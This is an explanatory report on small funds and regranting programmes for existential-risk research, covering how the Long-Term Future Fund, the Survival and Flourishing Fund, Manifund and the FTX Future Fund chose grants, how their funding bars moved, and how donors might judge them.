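# Small Funds and Regranting for Existential-Risk Research: How They Choose Grants, What the Grants Achieved, and How to Judge the Funds

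## What these funds do and where their money comes from

Small funds for existential-risk research are charitable programmes that pay individuals and young organisations to work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of their money goes to work on the dangers of advanced AI, with smaller sums for biosecurity and other threats. Grants usually range from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars. The funds developed in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. The oldest fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), opened in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026.

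### One grant from donor to grantee

In 2025 Alignment Ecosystem Development applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for general support, which is money a grantee may spend on any of its costs. SFF runs the evaluation and a wealthy donor pays, who that year was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve evaluators in three tracks stated how much they valued funding each applicant, and an algorithm turned their answers into dollar amounts. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $91,000 for the project, with $86,000 from the main track and $5,000 from a track concerned with freedom. The total includes $10,000 that the project won earlier as a "Speculation Grant", an advance available before a round ends.

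The formal recipient of Tallinn's money is Ashgro, a charity that acts as the project's fiscal sponsor. Ashgro accepts donations for projects that have no charitable status of their own and passes the money on to them.

A pooled fund combines money from many donors, and a few people decide where it goes. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, ran one called the Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and its staff made six grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was also a pooled fund. Donors gave to EA Funds, now the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and a committee of fund managers investigated applications and voted on them. The LTFF was not a separate legal entity. When a departing chair wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, EA Funds was a sponsored project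 of Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity. By 2026 CEA carried the legal risk of the grants.

In regranting, a donor or fund gives chosen individuals a budget each, and these regrantors make grants at their own discretion, without a committee. Manifund, an online platform where proposals and grants are public, has worked this way since 2023. SFF's S-process (for "simulation process") is somewhere between regranting and a committee, since each evaluator influences the grants in proportion to how much the donor trusts them.

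### The terms for judging a grant

Suppose a fund has $1 million and applications asking for $3 million. Its managers rank the applications by expected value per dollar and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The value per dollar at which they stop is the funding bar, and the last application they accept is a marginal grant. Another $50,000 donation pays for one more grant near the bar. Donors should therefore care about the quality of the marginal grant, which may be far worse than the average grant and worse still than the successes a fund advertises.

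A funder's bar, meaning how cost-effective a grant must be to get funded, depends on how much money is available. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) describes an example from global health. GiveWell, which recommends charities in poor countries, lowered its bar during 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, lowered its bar from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000 times.

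Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a project worth V needs funding to go ahead, and there is a probability p that another funder would have paid for it. If the grant frees that funder to spend the money on something worth W, the expected counterfactual impact is (1 − p)V + pW. With V at 100, p at 60% and W at 50, this is 40 + 30 = 70. A grant can have excellent results and still change much less than V if another funder would have paid for the project and had nothing nearly as good to fund instead.

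Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few will achieve enough to justify them all. It makes sense when results follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few grants account for most of the total value. EA Funds expects this pattern in early-stage grants and warns donors that most will return little or nothing. A hypothetical fund might make 100 grants of $40,000, of which 97 achieve nothing and three are worth $3 million each. It would have spent $4 million and produced $9 million of value.

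The pattern also makes such a fund hard to evaluate. A retrospective evaluation compares what a finished grant produced with what the funder expected. An evaluator who picks 20 of those 100 grants at random has a 51% chance of seeing none of the three successes, and would then probably conclude that the fund was worthless.

### Why small funds exist beside a large one

The main reason is staff time. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Thirty million dollars over some 240 working days is $125,000 a day. If the grantmaker spends a full day checking a $25,000 application, the foundation forgoes five times that amount in other grants.

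Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders and their grants, lists 232 grants worth $409 million from Coefficient's two relevant funds in 2025, or about $1.8 million each. The LTFF's 20 grants that year averaged $58,000. Coefficient makes some small grants, down to $12,000, but has been moving away from them. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. By November BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and it took five days on average to decide on each one.

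Newcomers also have no track record. Much of Coefficient's work is renewing and enlarging grants to past recipients that did well, or identifying a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it. Neither route suits someone with an untested idea and no connections. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens at all, and that open applications bring in projects no funder would have thought to request.

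This shows only that a large foundation is badly placed to make small grants, not that the grants are worth making. They take a lot of work for small funds too. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million and 33 received money. That is about $1,700 of grant money for every application somebody had to read or screen out. Unusual grants take even more work. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, to for-profit companies or to work close to policy, and that these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk for CEA. Over time he began to avoid some of them. So the grants that most justify having a small fund can also be the hardest for its host organisation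 to process.

Checking grants less closely is the obvious way for a fund to save money, but people in the field disagree about how much worse it makes the grants. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, pointed out that SFF hires part-time evaluators for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on common-sense judgements. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or SFF does harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can do well and still fall below Coefficient's bar, or still be waiting in its queue. He added that he knew things about some SFF grantees that made him pessimistic, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them. That seems a fair worry, but he gave no examples, and settling it would take evidence of what the grants achieved.

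### The funds from 2017 to 2026

- **2017:** The Centre for Effective Altruism starts the LTFF.
- **2019:** SFF begins, with Tallinn's money.
- **2022:** The FTX Future Fund tries regranting on a large scale and ends in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses.
- **2023:** Austin Chen, formerly of the prediction site Manifold Markets, founds Manifund.
- **July 2026:** Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, announces Lightcone Commons, which runs a version of the S-process for several donors at once.
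- **August 2026:** The LTFF announces its closure, and EA Funds opens the Transformative AI Fund with a new team.
- **September 2026:** SFF announces its largest round, with about $63 million in recommendations.
- **Late 2026:** The LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing, plan their last grants, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

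| Fund | Years active | Total granted | Typical grant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Just under $35M | $5,000–$200,000 | Committee of fund managers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019– | About $216M | $390,000 on average in 2025 | Part-time evaluators, through the S-process, and the donor |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | No settled figure | Thousands to millions of dollars | Staff, and regrantors with their own budgets |
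| Manifund | 2023– | About $13M since January 2025 | $41,000 per project on average in 2025 | Regrantors and individual donors |
| Lightcone Commons | 2026– | About $45M expected from the first round | Not public by November 2026 | Part-time evaluators, through the S-process; donors choose whom to follow |
| Transformative AI Fund | 2026– | Nothing public by November 2026 | Usually under $150,000 | A small staff under a full-time head |

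The totals are not directly comparable. EA Funds says the LTFF has made more than 820 grants, but the public grants database lists only 700, worth $30.6 million, so it omits roughly one grant in seven. SFF's figures include money that may not be paid. Of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. FTX failed before its fund had paid everything its staff had promised. The LTFF's range of grant sizes comes from the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and describes the fund's practice before its giving fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

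### How large the field is

The rows of Manifund's November table add up to about $566 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Both totals are rough, because Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and counts some money twice where one funder pays through another. Manifund is also one of the funds in the table. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. SFF, Manifund and the LTFF made up about 7.5% of the 2025 total. SFF, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund make up about 6.5% of the 2026 total, so the small funds are expected to grow almost as fast as the other funders.

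Coefficient accounts for more than half of the money in both years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 covers two whole funds, including some work outside those areas. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF has ever granted.

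Governments now fund this research as well. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million in funding from public bodies, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and then funded 60. If all the money went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000, roughly ten times an LTFF grant.

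The small funds are also less separate from the large one than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, funded $29.0 million of SFF's 2026 recommendations, and Tallinn funded the other $34.1 million. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons. When a small fund spends Moskovitz's money, much of what it adds comes from having different people choose the grants.

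### The money expected from AI companies

Most forecasts of new giving go back to Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, who published the essay "The third wave of American philanthropy" in May 2026. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports her estimate that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion, the lower end of the $37–100 billion a year that EA Funds attributes to her. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the same model implied about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

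*Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* explains that these figures combine the OpenAI Foundation with Anthropic's founders and employees, so they don't show what employees alone will give. Its own "fairly conservative" figure is around $50 billion a year.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the founders can withdraw their pledge. Canelakes adds that the value of all this giving, including a company match of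 up to three dollars for each dollar an employee gives, depends on the share price.

The assumed rate of spending may be the weakest part of the forecast. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* observed that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, compared with the 10% in Ransohoff's model. At that historical rate, $370 billion would produce about $4–6 billion in giving a year. The comparison is a little unfair because she counts money already meant for charity, while the historical rate covers giving by wealthy people in general. The same contributor thought her figure could also be far too low.

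How much of this money will reach existential-risk work is also a guess. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, while Pollard found that charities in global health and animal welfare were preparing to compete for the same donors. In July the funder bulletin's compiler said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big AI safety funders were still the long-established ones.

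If the money does come, it is unclear how small funds should respond. EA Funds thinks organisations able to absorb large grants will be scarce, and wants to start more of them now with small initial grants. Coefficient says its own limit is staff time. Parikh doubts that hours of evaluation are the main constraint. He puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others underrate, and thinks people who do research or run organisations are better at this than full-time grantmakers. EA Funds was raising money when it made its case and Coefficient was hiring, so both claims should probably be discounted somewhat.

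## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on part-time fund managers, most of whom also did the kind of work the fund paid for. For each application, one manager investigated and gave a score, and colleagues could add their own. The fund made the grant if the average score met a threshold, which depended on how much donors had given, so an application that succeeded one year could fail the next.

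### From application to payment

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time, and applicants could ask the fund to leave their grant out of its public reports. The fund first rejected plainly unsuitable applications without investigating them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, counted 825 applications over eleven months, and the fund rejected 153 of them at this stage.

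An application that passed initial screening went to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator might read the applicant's earlier work, arrange an interview, call references or consult an outside expert.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, describes how the fund assessed Adam Shimi, who wanted $60,000 to move from theoretical computer science into AI safety research. Adam Gleave, a fund manager, investigated the application. He usually set a high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. But Shimi had finished a doctorate and written a good literature review, and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had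 only six citations. The fund made the grant, and Hubinger stayed out of the vote because he was also a temporary fund manager.

Fund managers rarely did a full calculation. Caleb Parikh, who later led the fund, guessed in 2023 that they made explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants. One manager described a shortcut of comparing a proposed grant with several smaller ones that were only just worth making. For example, a $90,000 application might have to beat three such grants of $30,000 each.

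When managers did calculate, their estimates were rough. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would allow a PhD student to do another 2 to 8 productive hours of research a week. Over 50 weeks, that is 100 to 400 hours, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would have been very happy to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, mildly in favour of paying $100, and inclined against paying $200. He added that these prices could be four times higher or lower depending on the person. Because the ranges were so wide, his opinion of the student mattered more than the calculation.

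The investigator then wrote up the case and scored it from −5 to +5, and the other managers could read the write-up and vote. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, an August 2023 post by Linch Zhang and Parikh, gives the funding bar as an average score of 2.9, up from 2.5 before July. The invented scores below show how small a difference could separate a grant from a rejection.

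| Investigator | Second manager | Third manager | Average | Bar of 2.5 | Bar of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | Funded | Rejected |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 | Funded | Funded |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 2.67 | Funded | Rejected |

With three voters, one manager who changes a score by a single point moves the average by a third of a point, which is most of the gap between the two bars. One enthusiastic manager could get a project funded that two colleagues found mediocre, provided they didn't dislike it. A manager who thought a project harmful could block it even if the other two gave it full marks. This matters because some AI safety work may do damage. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund with some of the same managers, has nearly the same procedure. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists two particular worries: work that speeds up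 AI progress, and work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

Most applications in 2023 did not get three votes, however. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that only one manager, the investigator, looked at most of them, and that she acted as a second reviewer. The investigator's judgement must therefore have decided a large share of the grants. The scores are also imprecise, because managers mostly tried to work out whether an application would clear the funding bar and didn't score precisely when the answer was obvious. A project with a 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one with a 2, or even better than one with a 3.5.

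Approved grants then went through legal checks. In the fund's early years, its managers formally only made recommendations. CEA, the host charity, checked that it could make each payment and that the grant fitted its charitable purposes. At the ARM Fund, reviewers who know charity law do these checks, and almost every grant passes. Grant administrators then handle the paperwork.

Some approved money was paid late or not at all. In the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues covered, the fund approved 159 grants worth $6.3 million and paid 141 worth $5.4 million. For a researcher like the one above, much of the grant was salary. The fund often offered new grantees roughly 70% of what it thought they could earn in industry. It wanted to avoid losing talented people to companies without attracting applicants who mainly wanted a comfortable income and little supervision.

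The fund's follow-up after paying grants varied. One grantee, who studied American rules on prediction markets, wrote a final report for EA Funds. In 2019 a fund manager arranged for MIRI researchers to assess the work of three people he had recommended. Repeat applications also gave the managers a reason to look at what grantees had done with their last grant. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student working on AI alignment, received $30,000 in 2019 and another $30,000 grant listed in the 2021 report.

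### From a few rounds a year to 90 applications a month

Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, ran the Long-Term Future Fund at first and made two rounds of grants, mostly to established organisations. A new committee took over in 2018, and from November that year it made smaller, more speculative grants and explained them at length. By December 2020 the fund had five volunteer managers and two advisers, one of whom was Beckstead.

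The $923,150 round of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced in April 2019 shows the new approach. Three organisations received $250,000 between them, and 20 individuals received the rest, about $34,000 each. The fund had closed applications after a month, but it reopened them for two more weeks when a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000. The managers voted independently and then talked until they agreed.

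The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the public explanation. Some explanations were only a few lines long, while others, especially Oliver Habryka's, laid out the full reasoning. Habryka recommended Turner's first grant although he doubted that the research would solve the central problems of AI alignment. He admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, written up ideas early and asked for criticism. He also said he would probably not have recommended the grant if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. Explanations this candid are unusual for a funder, and they give outsiders specific reasoning to dispute. But readers still heard about each grant mainly from its strongest supporter.

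In 2020, the fund ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants per round. Bergal became chair in February 2021, brought in temporary "guest managers" and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. The May 2021 report covers $1,650,795 in grants, more than the fund spent in all of 2020. The fund's managers expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021.

The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

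| Period | Grants | Paid out | Average grant | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | About $1.3M | $38,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | $37,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | $38,000 | 19% |

The average grant size barely changed, so the fund grew by making more grants. In 2023 its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. Nine managers working 6.5 hours a week for 50 weeks would have about 2,900 hours between them. That would leave a little over three hours for each of the 878 applications the fund received in the year to March 2023, including interviews, references, write-ups, votes and all the managers' other work for the fund.

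The fund's managers could not keep up with applications. The median reply between January 2022 and April 2023 took 29 days, and the average across the fund's whole history was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits. Bergal took a fair share of the blame. She also thought the fund's structure was poorly suited to the number of applications. Its managers had main jobs elsewhere and no boss at the fund, so nobody could count on them to work regular hours or meet deadlines. Rolling applications had made this worse, since a manager could no longer set aside one busy fortnight per round. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, more people applied, money was scarcer and each decision became harder.

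The committee members also talked to each other less. Bergal described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had stopped requiring the detailed public write-ups because the managers were struggling just to evaluate applications. She had hoped the managers would keep writing them voluntarily, but they mostly didn't. Bergal defended the change by arguing that good grants mattered more than good explanations, and letting grantees stay anonymous probably did bring in some useful applications. But outsiders had much less information about the grants in the years when the fund was spending most. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked that their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, not be reported publicly.

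### How donations moved the funding bar

Until November 2022 an application needed an average score of about 2.0 to be funded. The fund then raised the bar to 2.5, after the money available for such work had fallen. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have missed the new bar. By July 2023 the fund had about $1 million in reserve and was spending about that much every month. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above its bar, and by August it had raised the bar to 2.9.

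Zhang and Parikh wanted to show donors what the next dollar would fund. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top to see how far down the list a given budget would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each part of the list, and Zhang combined them into fictional ones. Each row below describes a project that the fund would probably support only if it raised at least the amount shown over six months.

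| Raised in six months | Bar | A fictional grant that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which AI models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI and the future into Spanish |
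| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think very important |

The bar of 2.9 lay between the second and third rows, so a donor in August 2023 was paying for something a little better than the Spanish translation. The fund would have supported the work in the first row even without that donation.

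Zhang also described a typical applicant near the bar: a recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that a well-known mentor likes but the fund managers don't. The applicant has shown some commitment and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application would have won funding before November 2022 but narrowly missed the bar at 2.5.

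The ranking has weaknesses that its creators acknowledged. Scores far from the bar were imprecise, so the first and last rows are less reliable than the middle ones. The short descriptions also leave out most of what the managers knew about the applicants. The exercise assumed that more money would not attract better applications, which may have made the lower rows look worse than they would have been.

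Donors in 2023 also had to consider a match. Coefficient had historically supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money, and as the fund tried to become more independent, Coefficient offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave. The value of the match depended on what Coefficient would otherwise have done with the $2. A donor's dollar added only one dollar of value if Coefficient would have spent the money on something equally good, but three if it would have spent it on something useless. Zhang and Parikh told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an organisation that was better than the LTFF by enough to outweigh the match.

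The bar moved so much partly because the fund chose not to save from one year to the next. It would spread an unexpected donation over several months, but after a good fundraising year it planned to seek more applications and lower its bar. Zhang and Parikh argued that the managers had no special insight into when money would be most useful, and that donors could invest it better while they waited. Donors had also complained about funds that left their money unspent. These are reasonable arguments, but the policy was hard on applicants. The fund would have approved a proposal scoring 2.3 in October 2022 but rejected it a month later. It's also hard to plan a career change around a fund whose standards depend on the current quarter's donations.

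In November 2023, three months after the first post, the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictional cases, all of which it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. In November 2024 it described nine more, for $6,000 to $175,000 each, that had fallen just above or below the bar. In one, an engineer with a full-time job in industry asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with short, readable computer programs. In another, an experienced biosecurity researcher wanted $105,000 for ten months of work on standards for screening DNA orders, so that companies don't unknowingly make dangerous sequences for their customers. The most expensive was a three-year PhD on predicting how AI systems will behave.

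The people in these cases look stronger than Zhang's typical borderline graduate of the year before. Several had published in major venues, and the biosecurity researcher had already advised DNA companies and government agencies. Better people may have been applying, or the bar may have risen. The 2024 post, which describes every applicant in glowing terms, may also have left out the managers' doubts. It doesn't separate accepted cases from rejected ones, so readers can't tell from it exactly where the bar was.

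### Why the managers closed the fund

By August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. In its closing announcement, Parikh gave his own reasons for leaving and noted that other managers might disagree with some of them. He said that few others made grants for AI safety when the fund began, but that several funders had since set up large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, which made the fund less necessary.

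The managers also had other projects. Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, and Parikh wrote that such projects often felt more valuable than making grants directly. Bergal had seen the same problem in 2023. The fund struggled to hire managers, especially in technical AI alignment, because good researchers wanted to do research, and she wasn't convinced they should do anything else.

The third reason was legal friction with CEA. Most of the fund's grants had caused no difficulty, but Parikh had begun to avoid some of the unusual ones he liked most. He called CEA's caution reasonable and said he preferred to work elsewhere.

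All this came from a disagreement about who should make grants. Parikh accepted that dedicated staff make small grants at CEA go more smoothly. But he thought full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the practice of doing research or building an organisation. It usually takes years of work in an area to understand it deeply, and without that understanding it's hard to back a promising idea that other people look down on. He also thought past commitments make it harder for grantmakers to change direction quickly.

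A former fund manager who commented on Bergal's post took nearly the opposite view and wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The commenter wrote that fund managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or support, and that they moved money mainly within their own social circles, with little supervision. The commenter had become sceptical of this after FTX's collapse.

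The case against part-time managers is better documented, because the fund measured its slow replies and Bergal traced them to how it was organised. Parikh's claim is about the quality of judgement, and neither side compared the grants that part-time and full-time managers would have made from the same applications. His argument also has to hold given the arithmetic above. Deep knowledge of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, helps a manager a lot in judging an interpretability project in three hours, but much less in judging a biosecurity workshop, and the LTFF accepted applications for both.

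The fund had about $3.7 million left to give away, so it doesn't seem to have ended for lack of money. The managers decided that up to three quarters, about $2.8 million, would go to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They kept the final say over this share. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start a successor at EA Funds. Parikh thought this split honoured donors' intentions and avoided lowering the bar for grants just to spend the money.

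It also meant that LTFF managers were sending money through a platform that one of them had founded. Lightcone Commons waived its 5% fee on the transfer, which would have been about $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, since in a field this small many of the recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

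### A successor with full-time staff

When the LTFF's managers handed over the fund's money, Parikh argued against handing over its name too, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own reputation. EA Funds therefore opened the new fund as the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August 2026, the date the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives for both announcements.

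Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, another funder, and before that worked on AI in venture capital and finance. EA Funds also planned to hire an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants, and someone to run operations across all its funds. It is following the model of its Animal Welfare Fund, which has raised significant money since Karolina Sarek became its full-time head. EA Funds believes her appointment was the main reason, but the fundraising is weak evidence about the quality of grants, since a fund can raise more money without spending it better.

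The new fund kept the LTFF's open application form. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000–$150,000 and should rarely exceed $300,000. Unlike the LTFF, the new fund supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. The DNA-screening project from the 2024 post and the biosecurity collaboration that Zhang and Parikh placed in their top row might not qualify today.

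Full-time staff should make replies faster and more reliable, which would address Bergal's main complaint about the old fund. They don't by themselves solve the legal problem, because CEA still hosts the fund. The new fund still covers grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy, and Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were improving the process for these grants. It is also unclear how Lundin's team will get the specialist knowledge that Parikh thought only practitioners have. EA Funds wanted its new associate to know the field well enough to hold independent views, which is a lower standard than years of research in it.

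EA Funds declined to promise a response time until it was confident it could meet one. It promised quarterly reports with response times, totals by grant size and area, and explanations of representative grants, and it asked readers to judge the fund by them. The first report was due before the end of 2026. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund as a programme it supports but has not yet evaluated.

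## The FTX Future Fund's trial of regranting

The FTX Future Fund ran the first large trial of regranting in this field. It opened in late February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier run the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), led its small team. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund*, the team planned to make at least $100 million in grants that year, and possibly $1 billion. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, nearly four times what the LTFF gave away in nine years.

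To learn how to give away money on that scale, the team tested regranting and a public call for applications. Its staff also made grants to projects they came across themselves. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) compared the results and said they were most excited about regranting. The update is the main record of the trial because FTX went bankrupt that November.

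### How a regrant worked

By its launch, the FTX Future Fund had invited 21 regrantors, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and lowered the smallest budgets to $100,000. It also recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could suggest grants on a short form. It set aside over $100 million for the trial, which would last until the end of September.

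A regrantor found a person or project, worked out what the money was for and sent the fund a recommendation. The staff presumed they would approve it. They checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the effective altruism community, and they usually answered within 72 hours. The fund then paid the grantee. Regrantors handled everything else, including all communication with the grantee, and were responsible for the quality of their work.

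The fund looked for regrantors with ideas it would probably miss. It preferred people who didn't already have easy access to money, and it warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. It was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that other funders in the movement already supported.

The fund chose partly at random who joined which version of the programme. This helped prevent quarrels, since people without a budget couldn't be sure the fund had judged them unworthy of one. It could also have allowed a fair comparison between similar people with and without budgets, but the June update doesn't include one.

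The fund paid regrantors according to how many grants they made and how good the grants seemed. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded. Research can take years to produce results, so later funding is a convenient early sign of success. But this bonus rewarded regrantors for predicting what the fund's staff would like. It gave them a reason to pick projects similar to those the fund already supported, although the programme was meant to find projects the fund would overlook.

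The staff could refuse any recommendation, so regrantors influenced where the money went but did not control it. People without budgets had much less influence. One recommender reported that the fund approved 11 of his 21 suggestions, worth 32% of the money he had asked for. Someone approached by a regrantor thought the regrantor was mainly trying to guess what the team would accept. These are only two people's experiences, but the second is unsurprising given how the fund paid regrantors.

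### The argument from local knowledge

The case for regranting depends on what people learn about others by working near them. A biologist who has shared a laboratory with a graduate student for two years, for example, knows whether the student finishes projects and takes criticism well, while a funder would have to guess from references and an interview. She may also notice that the student wants to work on pandemics before the student has thought of applying for a grant. If she has a budget, she can offer the money that week.

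Regranting might therefore help a funder find more opportunities, judge them more accurately and spend less staff time on each. It may bring one of these benefits without the others. For example, a regrantor with many friends may find dozens of unknown people but judge them poorly.

The fund's best example was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm, and the fund approved the grant within 24 hours. He took the $175,000 to research and write about biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The grant's effect on his career is unusually clear, because he would probably have joined the firm without it. But the fund chose this case to show why speed matters, so it is probably one of its better grants. The case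 also doesn't show that his work reduced the risk of a pandemic.

A regrantor on Manifund, a later programme, found local knowledge less useful than he had expected. He had a wide network and had previously been good at selecting people from it, so he thought he would have an advantage. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, his account of the experience, credits only one of his grants to asking his network for recommendations, and one more to private knowledge he would have had anyway. He still hoped the network would help in future. One person's grants can't settle how useful local knowledge is, but they are a reason to check how regrantors found their projects before crediting their connections.

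### Three ways to spend $132 million

Beckstead and colleagues reported the following figures for the fund's first four months.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | About $31M | $26–27M | About $73M |
| Average size | $185,000 | $380,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $500,000 or more | 11, worth $23M | 14, worth $15M | 16, worth $71M |
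| For AI | 60, worth $11M | 15, worth $5M | 1, worth $5M |
| For biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | 11, worth $1M | 16, worth $12M | 3, worth $18M |
| The fund's opinion | Most excited about it | Fine, but less exciting | About as expected |

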